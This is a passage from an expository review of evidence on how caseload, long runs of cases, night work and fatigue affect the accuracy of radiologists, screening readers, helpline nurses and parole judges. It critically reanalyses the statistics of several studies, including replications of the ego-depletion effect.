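Fifteen of the 49 errors occurred on days with a below-average workload. If the risk of error per case were constant, and daily output followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 46% of the mean, roughly 32% of the errors, or 15 to 16, would fall on such days. But 49 errors are too few to rule out a modest effect of workload. A later study at the same hospital linked workload to 103 errors on PET/CT scans, again by comparing the workload on error days with each doctor's average.

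### Comparing examinations instead of shifts

The remedy is to compare examinations that contain an error with examinations that don't. Both kinds come from busy shifts more often than from quiet ones, so any difference between them needs another explanation.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, did this with records from the same database. For each of 564 examinations with an error, they randomly selected up to two error-free examinations of the same type read by the same radiologist, giving 1,019 comparison examinations. Without matching on the radiologist, short lists could look safe just because a careful radiologist had read them.

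The examinations with an error came from shifts averaging 50.0 examinations, and the comparison examinations, which had no error, came from shifts averaging 45.4. In the earlier study, the average shift without an error contained only 34.09 examinations. The higher figure of 45.4 is an average over examinations rather than shifts, and it is close to what the formula for size-biased sampling gives. Most of the original gap was therefore present among examinations on which nobody had found a mistake.

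The remaining gap of 4.6 examinations is hard to attribute to chance. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.27 for shift volume. This is probably the ratio for an increase of one standard deviation, about 23 examinations, because the difference between the two averages implies a ratio of 1.23 on that scale, close to the unadjusted estimate of 1.22. When errors are rare, odds and risks are nearly the same, so on this reading, 23 more examinations in a shift is associated with about a 27% higher risk of error on each one.

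Suppose a radiologist goes from reading 34 examinations in a shift to 57, and the risk of error per examination rises from 2.4 to 3.0 in 1,000. Her expected number of errors per shift slightly more than doubles. Most of that increase comes from reading more examinations, and would occur even if an equally accurate colleague read the extra ones. Only the rise from 2.4 to 3.0 results from concentrating the work in one shift.

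The figure of 1.27 also doesn't mainly reflect hurrying on individual scans, because the statistical model already adjusts for interpretation time. Tiredness and interruptions could help explain the rest. But the researchers defined interpretation time as the minutes since the radiologist finished the previous report, which includes phone calls and breaks, so the model separates these influences only crudely.

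Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* reports that on weekends radiologists read 20.4% of the examinations with errors and 13.8% of those without. The link between volume and error held on weekdays but not on weekends. The researchers thought this was partly because there were fewer weekend examinations, but they also suspected that weekend work changes the relationship. Only about 115 of the errors fell on weekends, too few to show whether it does.

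### Errors per 1,000 examinations

A more direct method is to divide the number of errors by the number of examinations at each level of shift volume. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) did this in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, using 643 errors from the same database and excluding shifts with ten or fewer examinations. The overall rate was 2.36 errors per 1,000 examinations. Size-biased sampling does not distort rates calculated this way, because the denominator is the number of examinations.

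| Number of groups | Examinations in the shift | Errors per 1,000 examinations | Odds of an error compared with the lightest shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 26 or fewer | 1.59 | – |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 | 1.63 |
| Three | 19 or fewer | 1.34 | – |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 | 1.40 |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 | 1.94 |
| Four | 24 or fewer | 1.59 | – |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 | 1.91 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 | 1.30 |

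The rate at 67 to 90 examinations is 2.26 times the rate at 19 or fewer, which makes it 126% higher, not 226% as the paper states. The two rates also come from different ways of dividing the shifts. When the shifts are divided into four groups, the rate at 67 to 90 examinations is 91% above that of the lightest group. The paper claims that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could cut errors by 57%, but a fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is a cut of 43%, and 57% is the share that would remain.

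Even with these corrections, the differences are large. But the researchers set the boundaries by having a computer try the possible divisions and keep the one that separated the groups most sharply. This tends to exaggerate differences, because the chosen boundaries are likely to be ones where chance has widened the gap. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole trend. The rates imply that shifts of 26 or fewer examinations contained about 22% of all examinations but fewer than 100 of the errors, compared with about 140 if errors had been spread evenly across examinations.

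The exact boundaries are much less reliable. The upper limit of the lightest group was 26, 19 or 24 examinations, depending on how many groups the researchers asked for and how finely the computer searched. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of between 19 and 26 examinations per shift, but the data don't show a sudden drop in accuracy there. The apparent improvement above 90 examinations is no more reliable, because such shifts were rare and the difference from the lightest group could be due to chance.

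The analysis also made no adjustment for other differences between light and heavy shifts. Shifts at the hospital lasted from 6 to 12 hours, so 26 examinations could mean a busy short shift or a quiet long one. The longest shifts were at weekends, when errors were more frequent. The researchers point out that bias could also run in the opposite direction, because heavy shifts may contain more simple examinations, such as normal head scans. If so, the table understates the harm of a heavy shift.

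Finally, the hospital probably found only a small share of its errors. It identified them through later corrections to reports and a scheme in which each radiologist on clinical duty reviewed three randomly chosen examinations. Published rates of major error in radiology are between 2% and 6%, or 20 to 60 per 1,000, so the database may contain only one error in every 8 to 25. This matters if errors from light and heavy shifts are not equally likely to be found. For example, if heavy shifts include more patients who soon have another scan, colleagues will discover a larger share of the errors from those shifts.

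All three neuroradiology studies use the same hospital's database for about the same years, so they don't independently confirm one another. The matched comparison is the most convincing because it holds the radiologist and the type of examination constant. The 2024 rates are useful mainly for showing that the association holds across a wide range of volumes, not just on a few extreme shifts.

### Residents and radiographers

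Errors are easier to find in studies of residents, who are doctors still training as radiologists. A senior radiologist normally checks every report that a resident issues on call, so researchers don't have to wait for someone to find a mistake by chance.

Wildman-Tobriner, Cline and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Resident On-Call Performance*, compared preliminary and final reports for 4,695 abdominal CT examinations from 518 weekend shifts. They found 145 discrepancies that could have affected a patient's immediate treatment. The odds of a discrepancy were about three times as high on shifts with at least 51 CT examinations as on shifts with 30 or fewer. Size-biased sampling doesn't explain this difference, because the researchers compared examinations. However, the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.19 to 6.46.

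They also counted the CT examinations that a resident read within half an hour before or after each one. With six or more, the odds of a discrepancy were 1.6 times as high as with five or fewer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3). The count is closer to a measure of time per case than of shift volume, and the result agrees in direction with the experiment in which radiologists read CT scans at double speed. However, the busy periods were not assigned at random, and they may have followed major accidents, which bring in patients with complicated injuries.

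A study of residents' night shifts, *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, found no sign that shift volume affected the rate of major discrepancies. Senior radiologists found 79 major discrepancies in 8,062 reports. The median shift volume was 50 examinations for reports with a major discrepancy and 52 for the rest. The odds ratio for volume was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.01).

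That interval is for a single additional examination. Over 23 additional examinations, the upper limit of 1.01 compounds to about 1.26, almost the same as the neuroradiologists' estimate, and the lower limit compounds to about 0.63. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that volume matters, but it can't rule out an effect close to the one found in neuroradiology.

At one Australian hospital, the radiographers who take the images also leave a brief comment for emergency doctors before a radiologist reports. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) compared 1,152 of these comments with the radiologists' reports and found no significant link between accuracy and the number of examinations per hour (p = 0.136). Accuracy ranged from 79% to 94% over the day, and was always below 85% in the hours when the department averaged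 more than seven examinations.

The workload figure was an average for the whole department at each hour of the day. Workload rose by nearly half from the night shift to the day shift, and by nearly half again in the evening, but the number of radiographers rose from one at night to two by day and three in the evening. Each radiographer therefore had about a quarter fewer examinations on those two shifts than at night. Cases where a radiographer was unsure or left no comment also counted as failures in the accuracy score, so a fall in the score needn't mean more wrong judgements. The study is good evidence that the service coped with its normal daily pattern, but it provides little evidence of what happens when one person has more to do.

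### Reading more cases in a year

Over a whole year, by contrast, a higher caseload is often associated with greater accuracy. In breast screening, radiologists who read many mammograms a year tend to do better than those who read few, chiefly because they raise fewer false alarms. Yearly volume is less consistently linked to the share of cancers detected.

One explanation is practice. About 1% of the women in the English screening data had cancer, so a reader who examines the required minimum of 5,000 women a year sees about 50 cancers, while one who examines 1,000 sees about ten. The higher-volume reader has more chances to learn what an early cancer looks like, and thousands more normal images to compare it with. Experienced radiologists also find abnormalities faster than residents and make fewer errors, which shows that training can improve both speed and accuracy.

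The other explanation is selection. Suppose a department has ten readers whose abilities never change, and it gives each of the five best 8,000 cases a year and each of the others 3,000. The high-volume readers will be more accurate even though nobody learned from the extra cases. Readers who find the work easy may also take on more of it, and those who do badly may give it up. A reader who recalls few women for further tests also finishes each batch sooner, so a higher threshold for recall can be a cause of higher volume as well as a result of it.

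To separate the two, researchers would need to follow the same readers as their yearly volume changes, much as Frakes and Wasserman followed patent examiners through their promotions, rather than compare different readers at one point in time. Practice probably matters most for people who read few cases, since someone who already sees 50 cancers a year has less to learn from the next ten. For the same reason, yearly figures don't justify giving 12,000 cases to a reader who handles 8,000 well.

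Readers can increase their yearly volume without heavier shifts by working more shifts. The neuroradiologists in the American studies all had similar yearly output, so differences in how much practice they had are unlikely to explain why their heavier shifts had more errors. But hiring more readers to lighten shifts can lower each reader's yearly volume. If ten readers share 50,000 mammograms a year, each reads an average of 5,000. With a third more readers, the average falls to about 3,750, well below the English minimum.

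### The dispute over limits

Radiologists disagree about whether there should be a limit on how many examinations they read. As Ivanovic and colleagues report, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that a radiologist read at most six CT or MR examinations an hour, or two if they are complex. In 2022, the Japanese College of Radiology recommended a maximum of four an hour. The American College of Radiology has issued no such guideline.

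Both sets of guidance limit the hourly pace. The British limits work out to an average of 10 minutes per examination, or 30 minutes for a complex one, and the Japanese limit to 15 minutes. Over a nine-hour shift without interruptions, the British maximum is 54 examinations, or 18 if all are complex, and the Japanese maximum is 36. The proposed American limit of 19 to 26 per shift is stricter than the Japanese one on a nine-hour day and, unlike the hourly limits, would stay the same however long the shift lasted.

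Supporters of limits cite the higher error rates on heavy shifts and the harm a missed finding can do. In a survey of 42 heads of academic neuroradiology divisions, the average answer for the best shift volume was 25 to 33 examinations. This shows that a limit in that range would not seem odd to senior radiologists, although the survey measured their opinions, not their accuracy.

Opponents of a limit on cases per shift accept that accuracy must fall at some workload but argue that nobody knows what that workload is. They add that radiologists differ widely and that some fast readers are as accurate as slower colleagues, so a single limit would hold back people who work well at a high pace. They also fear that radiologists forced to slow down will second-guess correct findings. In one laboratory search task with rare targets, making people respond more slowly did not reduce their errors.

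They also cite the history of American limits on residents' working hours. Bertrand Bell, the doctor who headed the commission behind New York's 80-hour week, later admitted that he had worked out the figure informally on his porch. Residents slept better under the limits, but studies have not found a consistent improvement in patient safety. The comparison with radiology is imperfect because shorter hours for residents mean more handovers between doctors, and a radiologist's report rarely depends on a handover. Still, the residents' case shows that a plausible limit can fail to bring the expected benefit.

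The most practical objection to limiting how many scans radiologists read in a shift is that the hospital must then lengthen their day, hire more of them or let patients wait. At the American hospital, where shifts averaged about 34 examinations, a cap of 26 would require at least 30% more shifts, and a cap of 19 would require about 80% more.

A hospital that can't hire could still share its work out more evenly. The average shift at the hospital studied contained about 34 examinations, but the average examination came from a shift of about 45. If every shift had the same volume, every examination would come from a shift of about 34. If the odds ratio of 1.27 for a difference of 23 examinations reflects a real effect of volume, evening out the shifts would reduce errors by about 10% without more radiologists. The hospital first responded by adjusting its workflow to avoid extreme volumes,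 without adding shifts.

A hospital could test much of this argument by applying a cap on cases per shift on randomly chosen days and comparing error rates with those on other days. If it counted only the errors that ordinarily come to light, it would need about 100,000 examinations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.4 to 3.0 errors per 1,000. If independent radiologists reread a sample blind and found errors in about 3% of examinations, 8,000 in each group would be enough to detect the same proportional rise.

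## Fatigue over a run of cases, a long shift or a night

Even a reviewer who has plenty of time for each case may become less accurate as the cases add up. Researchers have proposed three explanations for this and call all of them fatigue. The explanations predict different errors, over periods ranging from half an hour to a whole night.

### Vigilance decrement, decision fatigue and tiredness

The vigilance decrement is a fall in the detection of rare targets as a monitoring task goes on. The idea comes from the Second World War, when radar operators began to detect fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. To study this, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two steps instead of one. They did worse after half an hour, and he recommended shifts of no more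 than 30 minutes for such work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, who recount this history, note that rules on breaks in airport baggage screening and cervical cancer screening are still based on this idea.

Decision fatigue is the proposed tendency to make easier or default decisions after making many earlier ones. It is closely related to "ego depletion", a theory put forward by Roy Baumeister and colleagues in 1998, which holds that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use. If decisions use up the same store, a reviewer late in a session should choose whatever takes the least effort.

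Tiredness from long hours or lost sleep depends on how long someone has been awake and on their body clock, regardless of what they have been doing. In laboratory tests, people generally perform better as the day goes on and worse during the night (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019, *Fatigue in radiology*). A tired reviewer should find it harder to tell problem cases from sound ones, and so miss more problems and wrongly flag more sound cases.

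| | When it should appear | Misses | False alarms | Default choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Within about half an hour of continuous watching | Rise | Rise if sensitivity falls, fall if the threshold rises | No clear prediction |
| Decision fatigue | After many decisions, with recovery after a break | Rise if the default is to pass a case, fall if it is to stop it | Fall if the default is to pass a case, rise if it is to stop it | Rise |
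| Tiredness | Late in a long shift, or at night | Rise | Rise | No clear prediction |

Decision fatigue is the hardest of these to test, because almost any change in decisions over time can be made to fit it. If nurses refer more callers to a doctor late in the day, a researcher can say that referral was the easy choice. If they refer fewer, the researcher can say that sending callers home was the easy choice. For a fair test, researchers have to specify the easy choice before anyone looks at the data.

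### A trial with 1.2 million women

The largest test of the vigilance decrement at work is the English breast screening trial CO-OPS, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016). In England two readers examine every woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. If both readers start at the top of the list and become less vigilant towards the end, they will miss cancers in the same women. If one starts from the bottom, each will be fresh for the women the other reads last, so they should disagree more often. A third reader or a group then settles the disagreements, which should increase the number of cancers detected.

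The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. A computer randomly chose the reading order for each of 37,688 batches. In half of them the second reader worked in the same order as the first, and in the other half in the opposite order. Both readers worked backwards through some of the same-order batches, so that nobody could tell a batch's group from its direction.

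| | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Disagreements between readers | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval excludes an increase that large, so the result is evidence against it. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which would slightly dilute a real benefit. At most centres the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, but at the 16 centres where this was impossible, the detection rates were again 0.88% and 0.87%.

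The trial tested only the order of reading, so the researchers looked for a vigilance decrement directly by following each first reader's decisions through the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were practically the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), but recalls fell from 6.4% of women at the first position to 4.6% at the 40th. These percentages are higher than the overall recall rate of about 4% because they describe one reader's opinion, before colleagues had settled any disagreement.

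This trend is weaker evidence than the trial itself. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they had not planned it in the trial's published protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening* (2014). In their statistical model, the odds of recall fell by 17% over 40 cases, or by 11% after adjusting for the women's ages and whether they had attended before. About a third of the modelled fall therefore came from differences between the women.

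### Stricter readers, and perhaps a few more missed cancers

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so performance might not have had time to decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues largely addressed this objection in the later analysis of the same data, which followed readers for up to 200 women without a break. As the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds per woman. The researchers conclude that d′ stayed the same while readers raised their decision threshold, and they recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row if they wish.

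Readers in Norway changed in much the same way. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and found that both correct and false alarms became rarer as a run went on. The last two columns of the table show d′ and c, calculated from their estimates.

| Position in the run | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
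|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue hardly changed, but their threshold for flagging a case rose steadily. By the 300th woman they were missing about 18% of the cancers, up from 11%. The study probably understates the misses, because it counted a cancer only if at least one of the two radiologists had flagged it. If both become stricter late in a run, the data will omit the cancers they both overlook.

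The Norwegian fall in detection is compatible with the flat result that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found, although they see a partial conflict between the two. Their odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, this makes the odds about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. In Norway, cancers detected per 1,000 readings were 10% lower at the 200th position than at the 10th, which is within that range.

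A higher threshold alone would also produce a loss of that size. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 3.9% of healthy women, roughly the English figure at the start of a run. If her d′ stays the same and she becomes strict enough to recall only 2.5% of healthy women, she will catch about 74% of cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that the real loss is smaller, because English readers recall women so readily that the only ones a stricter reader stops recalling are those with minimal signs. Their data are consistent with either no loss or a small one.

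For every 1,000 women, a reader at the end of a long run recalls about 14 fewer than at the start and may miss 0.6 more cancers, some of which the second reader will catch.

The higher threshold may be due to expectation rather than fatigue. After a long series of normal mammograms, a reader may come to expect the next one to be normal, search it for less time and demand more evidence before recalling the woman. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It fits how English readers behaved after breaks. They recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day but only 4.7% after a pause of 20 minutes or more, as if the longer overnight break had reset their expectations more fully. If rest mainly restored ability, the longest breaks should have led to fewer false alarms, but they led to more.

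### Why radar operators differ from mammogram readers

A blip on a wartime radar screen soon vanished, so an operator whose attention wandered for a few seconds could miss it. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and English readers also decide when to take a break. Control over the pace seems to matter in other jobs too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of airport baggage screeners in which those who could work for up to an hour, with breaks when they chose, detected as many test threats as those working the usual 20 minutes. Performance did decline over time when the bags came quickly.

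Laboratory tests with medical images also suggest that accuracy declines over a session, though less clearly. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six experiments. The largest decline came in a test with 100 chest CT scans that scrolled past at a fixed speed. The share of abnormal scans that radiologists identified fell by 41 percentage points over the session. Half the scans were abnormal, so a low prevalence of disease cannot explain this decline. In a session of only 27 mammograms, by contrast, readers became better at identifying both cancers and healthy women.

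These results give little support to a universal limit of 20 or 30 minutes for people who review cases at their own pace. Such a limit makes more sense for people watching live events that disappear. The safe length of a session may also depend on the material. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, a training study of a scan that produces more images per woman than mammography, found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 scans in one batch.

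### Ego depletion in many laboratories

Laboratory work on ego depletion once seemed to firmly support the idea of decision fatigue. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control, another does an easier version, and both then take a second test of self-control. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise with Replication Science* that their own review of the published experiments found an average effect of d = 0.62. Here d (Cohen's d, which is unrelated to d′) is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. At d = 0.62, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group does worse than one from the other group about 67% of the time. But small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and when other researchers corrected for this, the effect shrank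 almost to zero.

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* reports the results of 23 laboratories running the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people, with the analysis plan fixed in advance. The effect was d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). With an effect of that size, a depleted person would do worse than a non-depleted person 51% of the time.

Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the task may not have depleted anyone. In Baumeister's original version, people first got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to resist the habit under more complicated rules. The replication had complicated rules but no habit to break. This is a reasonable criticism, and later projects used other tasks:

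- *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, found a small but statistically significant effect of d = 0.10. It rose to 0.16 after the researchers excluded people who might have answered at random.
- *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, found d = 0.06, which was not significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3.

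Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that even the 36-laboratory project does not settle whether the effect exists. A small effect may well exist, and in that project it seemed larger among people who said they felt tired. An effect of 0.6 no longer looks credible. But all these experiments used short tasks with volunteers, so they are weak evidence about someone who has been making difficult decisions for six hours.

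### Swedish nurses at the start and end of a shift

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline. The nurses take calls one after another and rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The study is a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They had worked out their methods on about 200,000 earlier records, and then applied them to 231,076 new ones from 174 nurses.

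They predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they personally gave most often for that type of complaint. They also expected tired nurses to give higher ratings on average, since sending a caller to a doctor is the safe choice when a nurse would rather not ask more questions.

The researchers mainly compared nurses in the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Morning nurses had by then worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken four. Both groups drew calls from the same queue in a practically random order, so the callers' problems could not explain a difference between the groups. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break, in periods when nurses had little rest between calls.

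| | Odds of giving the usual rating (95% interval) | Difference in urgency, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift compared with start | 1.07 times (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break compared with after | 0.91 times (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

Andersson and colleagues report that each of the four results was at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. For urgency at the end of a shift, this overstates the evidence for no effect, because their calculation allowed for effects of ten points or more on a four-point scale. Any realistic result looks like no effect by comparison. If one expects effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study was designed to detect, the urgency result favours neither hypothesis.

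The intervals are a better guide, and they allow for a rise in urgency of at most a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 0.14 points on the scale. The share of usual ratings could have risen from about 48% to 53% by the end of a shift, but not much further. Large effects are therefore very unlikely in this setting, though small ones remain possible. The study did not measure accuracy, so nurses who became worse at spotting serious cases but sent just as many callers to a doctor would have looked unchanged.

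An earlier study of a Scottish helpline, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), found the opposite. It used about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses to examine how often they arranged for the caller to see someone the same day. The odds of this cautious choice rose by 49% on average between one break and the next. They did not depend significantly on the number of calls or hours since the start of the shift, so the Scottish results match the Swedish ones on whole shifts and differ only on breaks. A 49% rise in odds is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, well outside the Swedish interval for breaks.

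The outcomes were not identical, and the Swedish researchers had to infer breaks from gaps of 8 to 40 minutes between calls, though the nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. Julia Allan, who led the Scottish study, helped review the Swedish plan. She raised this problem and suggested the 40-minute limit, according to the *Peer Review File* (2025) published by *Communications Psychology*. The Swedish comparison deserves more weight because the researchers had committed themselves to a definition of fatigue and a direction of effect, but breaks may still have mattered in Scotland.

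### Drift over the day

Many other studies report that doctors' decisions change as the day goes on. For example, doctors order fewer cancer screening tests and prescribe more antibiotics at late appointments. At one orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day session, but only about 20% of those they saw last. Emil Persson, who led that study, also co-wrote the Swedish helpline study.

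Such patterns may have causes other than fatigue. By late afternoon a clinic may be running behind, so doctors skip discussions of screening that could wait until the next visit. Patients who come after work may be younger or more hurried than morning patients. Receptionists may book likely candidates for surgery first. Prescribing an antibiotic can also be a quick way to end a consultation that has to be short, in which case the cause is limited time and a rested doctor would do the same.

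Ratings that change over the day can look like evidence of decision fatigue when the change has mostly another cause, as in the Swedish data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. But nurses at the end of a shift gave that rating at almost the same rate as nurses who had just arrived and were taking calls from the same queue. Andersson and colleagues think that the kinds of call change over the day, partly because ordinary clinics close. This problem, called case-order confounding, is also central to the dispute over parole judges.

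### Long shifts and nights

The evidence that tiredness from long hours reduces accuracy is somewhat stronger. The study of residents' night shifts that found no effect of shift volume did find an effect of hours worked. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that major discrepancies rose from about 1% of reports to 2% in the last two hours of the shift. But if the reports were spread evenly over 12 hours, fewer than 30 of the 79 major discrepancies fell in the last two hours, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The peak after ten hours in the teleradiology data adds little, because it is a count of errors, not a rate.

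Doctors who have finished their residency also make more errors at night. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) describes a study at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona of 10,090 body CT scans that 32 radiologists in advanced training read outside normal hours. Errors that affected patients' care occurred in 2% of daytime reports and 3% of night reports, and 69% of the radiologists did worse at night.

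Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found no such rise in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a study of junior emergency radiologists in Shanghai. Senior radiologists corrected 25% of junior colleagues' reports by day and 22% at night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Shanghai rates are much higher than the American ones because the juniors included trainees and the definition of a correction was broader, so only the trends are comparable.

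| | Errors, Arizona | Corrections, Shanghai | Reports per hour, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, first part | 1.1% | 28.9% | 30.3 |
| Day, second part | 2.6% | 22.2% | 23.6 |
| Night, first part | 2.5% | 22.9% | 30.1 |
| Night, second part | 3.7% | 19.0% | 10.3 |

In Arizona, errors more than doubled within the day shift, and they were as common in the afternoon as in the first half of the night. Hours already worked or a different mix of patients later in the day could explain the rise during the day shift, but darkness and lost sleep cannot. In Shanghai, corrections became less common as each shift went on, and the pace slowed. After two in the morning there were only ten reports an hour, so the juniors had about three times as long for each one as at the start of the night. The extra time may have more than made up for any tiredness.

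Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison by time of day in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, using almost 5.9 million examinations from an American teleradiology company. They counted a major discrepancy when the client hospital's final report differed seriously from the company's preliminary one. For common types of examination, the rate was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced types, it was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight.

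For advanced examinations, the rate of major discrepancies was about 50% higher at night, but that means only eight more per 10,000 examinations. For common examinations, the raw rates were nearly equal, yet Zhou and colleagues also report that the daytime risk was only 0.57 times the overnight risk. Adjustment for other factors might explain the mismatch between the raw rates and this ratio, but it would have to be very large, so the raw rates are safer to use.

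### Harder patients, fewer colleagues and tired checkers

Hospitals scan fewer people at night, and those patients are more often seriously ill or injured. Their images are harder to interpret, even for a well-rested radiologist. Separating common from advanced examinations, as Zhou and colleagues did, accounts for part of this difference in difficulty, but an advanced scan at three in the morning may still be harder to interpret than one of the same type at noon. Night staff also have fewer specialists to consult and may have to answer more of the telephone calls.

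Errors can also go unnoticed at night. In Shanghai, the senior radiologist who checked the reports worked the same shift as the junior who wrote them. If both were tired, the junior could have made more mistakes and the senior could have corrected fewer.

Tests with a fixed set of images avoid these problems, because neither the patients nor the staffing can change the right answers. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe several. In one, 40 radiologists and residents looked for fractures before and after a day's work. They rated a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one 88.5% of the time before work and 85.2% after, equivalent to a drop in d′ from about 1.7 to 1.5. This measure does not depend on a reader's threshold for calling an image abnormal. In another test, residents became less accurate at finding lung nodules after work, but experienced radiologists did not.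 A third found no difference in the detection of major fractures.

The decline was larger after a night. Twelve radiologists and residents who examined bone X-rays scored 0.926 for accuracy on a normal day and 0.806 on the morning after an overnight shift. The group was small, and tired people who know they are in a fatigue study may not try as hard as they would for a real patient. But case mix and staffing cannot explain the result, so at least part of the night-time rise in American hospitals is probably due to tiredness.

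A hospital could estimate how large that part is by copying the Swedish design. Where shifts overlap, it could randomly assign scans to radiologists about to go home and to others who have just arrived, and have a rested colleague check both sets blind. The result would help it decide whether to follow Zhou and colleagues' suggestion to keep advanced examinations for the daytime where possible. That would prevent errors if fatigue causes them, but not if the night's patients are simply harder to diagnose.

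## Parole decisions and judges' meal breaks

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for its journal, described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and the result became known as the "hungry judge" effect.

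Other writers have cited the study well over a thousand times. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, shows that people often cite it to argue for using software in court decisions, since software gets neither hungry nor tired. But a falling approval rate doesn't show that the judges were tired, because the boards may have heard weaker cases later in each session (case-order confounding).

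### Three sessions and two meals

The study covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards, which together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge. About 78% of the rulings were on parole requests, and the rest were on smaller matters such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison.

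A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided the day into three sessions. On average, judges stopped for the snack after about eight cases and for lunch after another eleven. The snack break lasted 38 minutes and the lunch break 57.

Danziger and colleagues adjusted for the severity of the crime, the months served, previous imprisonments, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. They also allowed for some judges being more lenient than others. The pattern remained, and all eight judges granted more requests at the start of a session than at the end.

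The researchers suggested that judges worn down by repeated decisions choose the easier option, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. This explanation draws on ego depletion, a theory that later did badly in large replications. Refusing did seem to take less work. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and their written decisions averaged 47 words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings.

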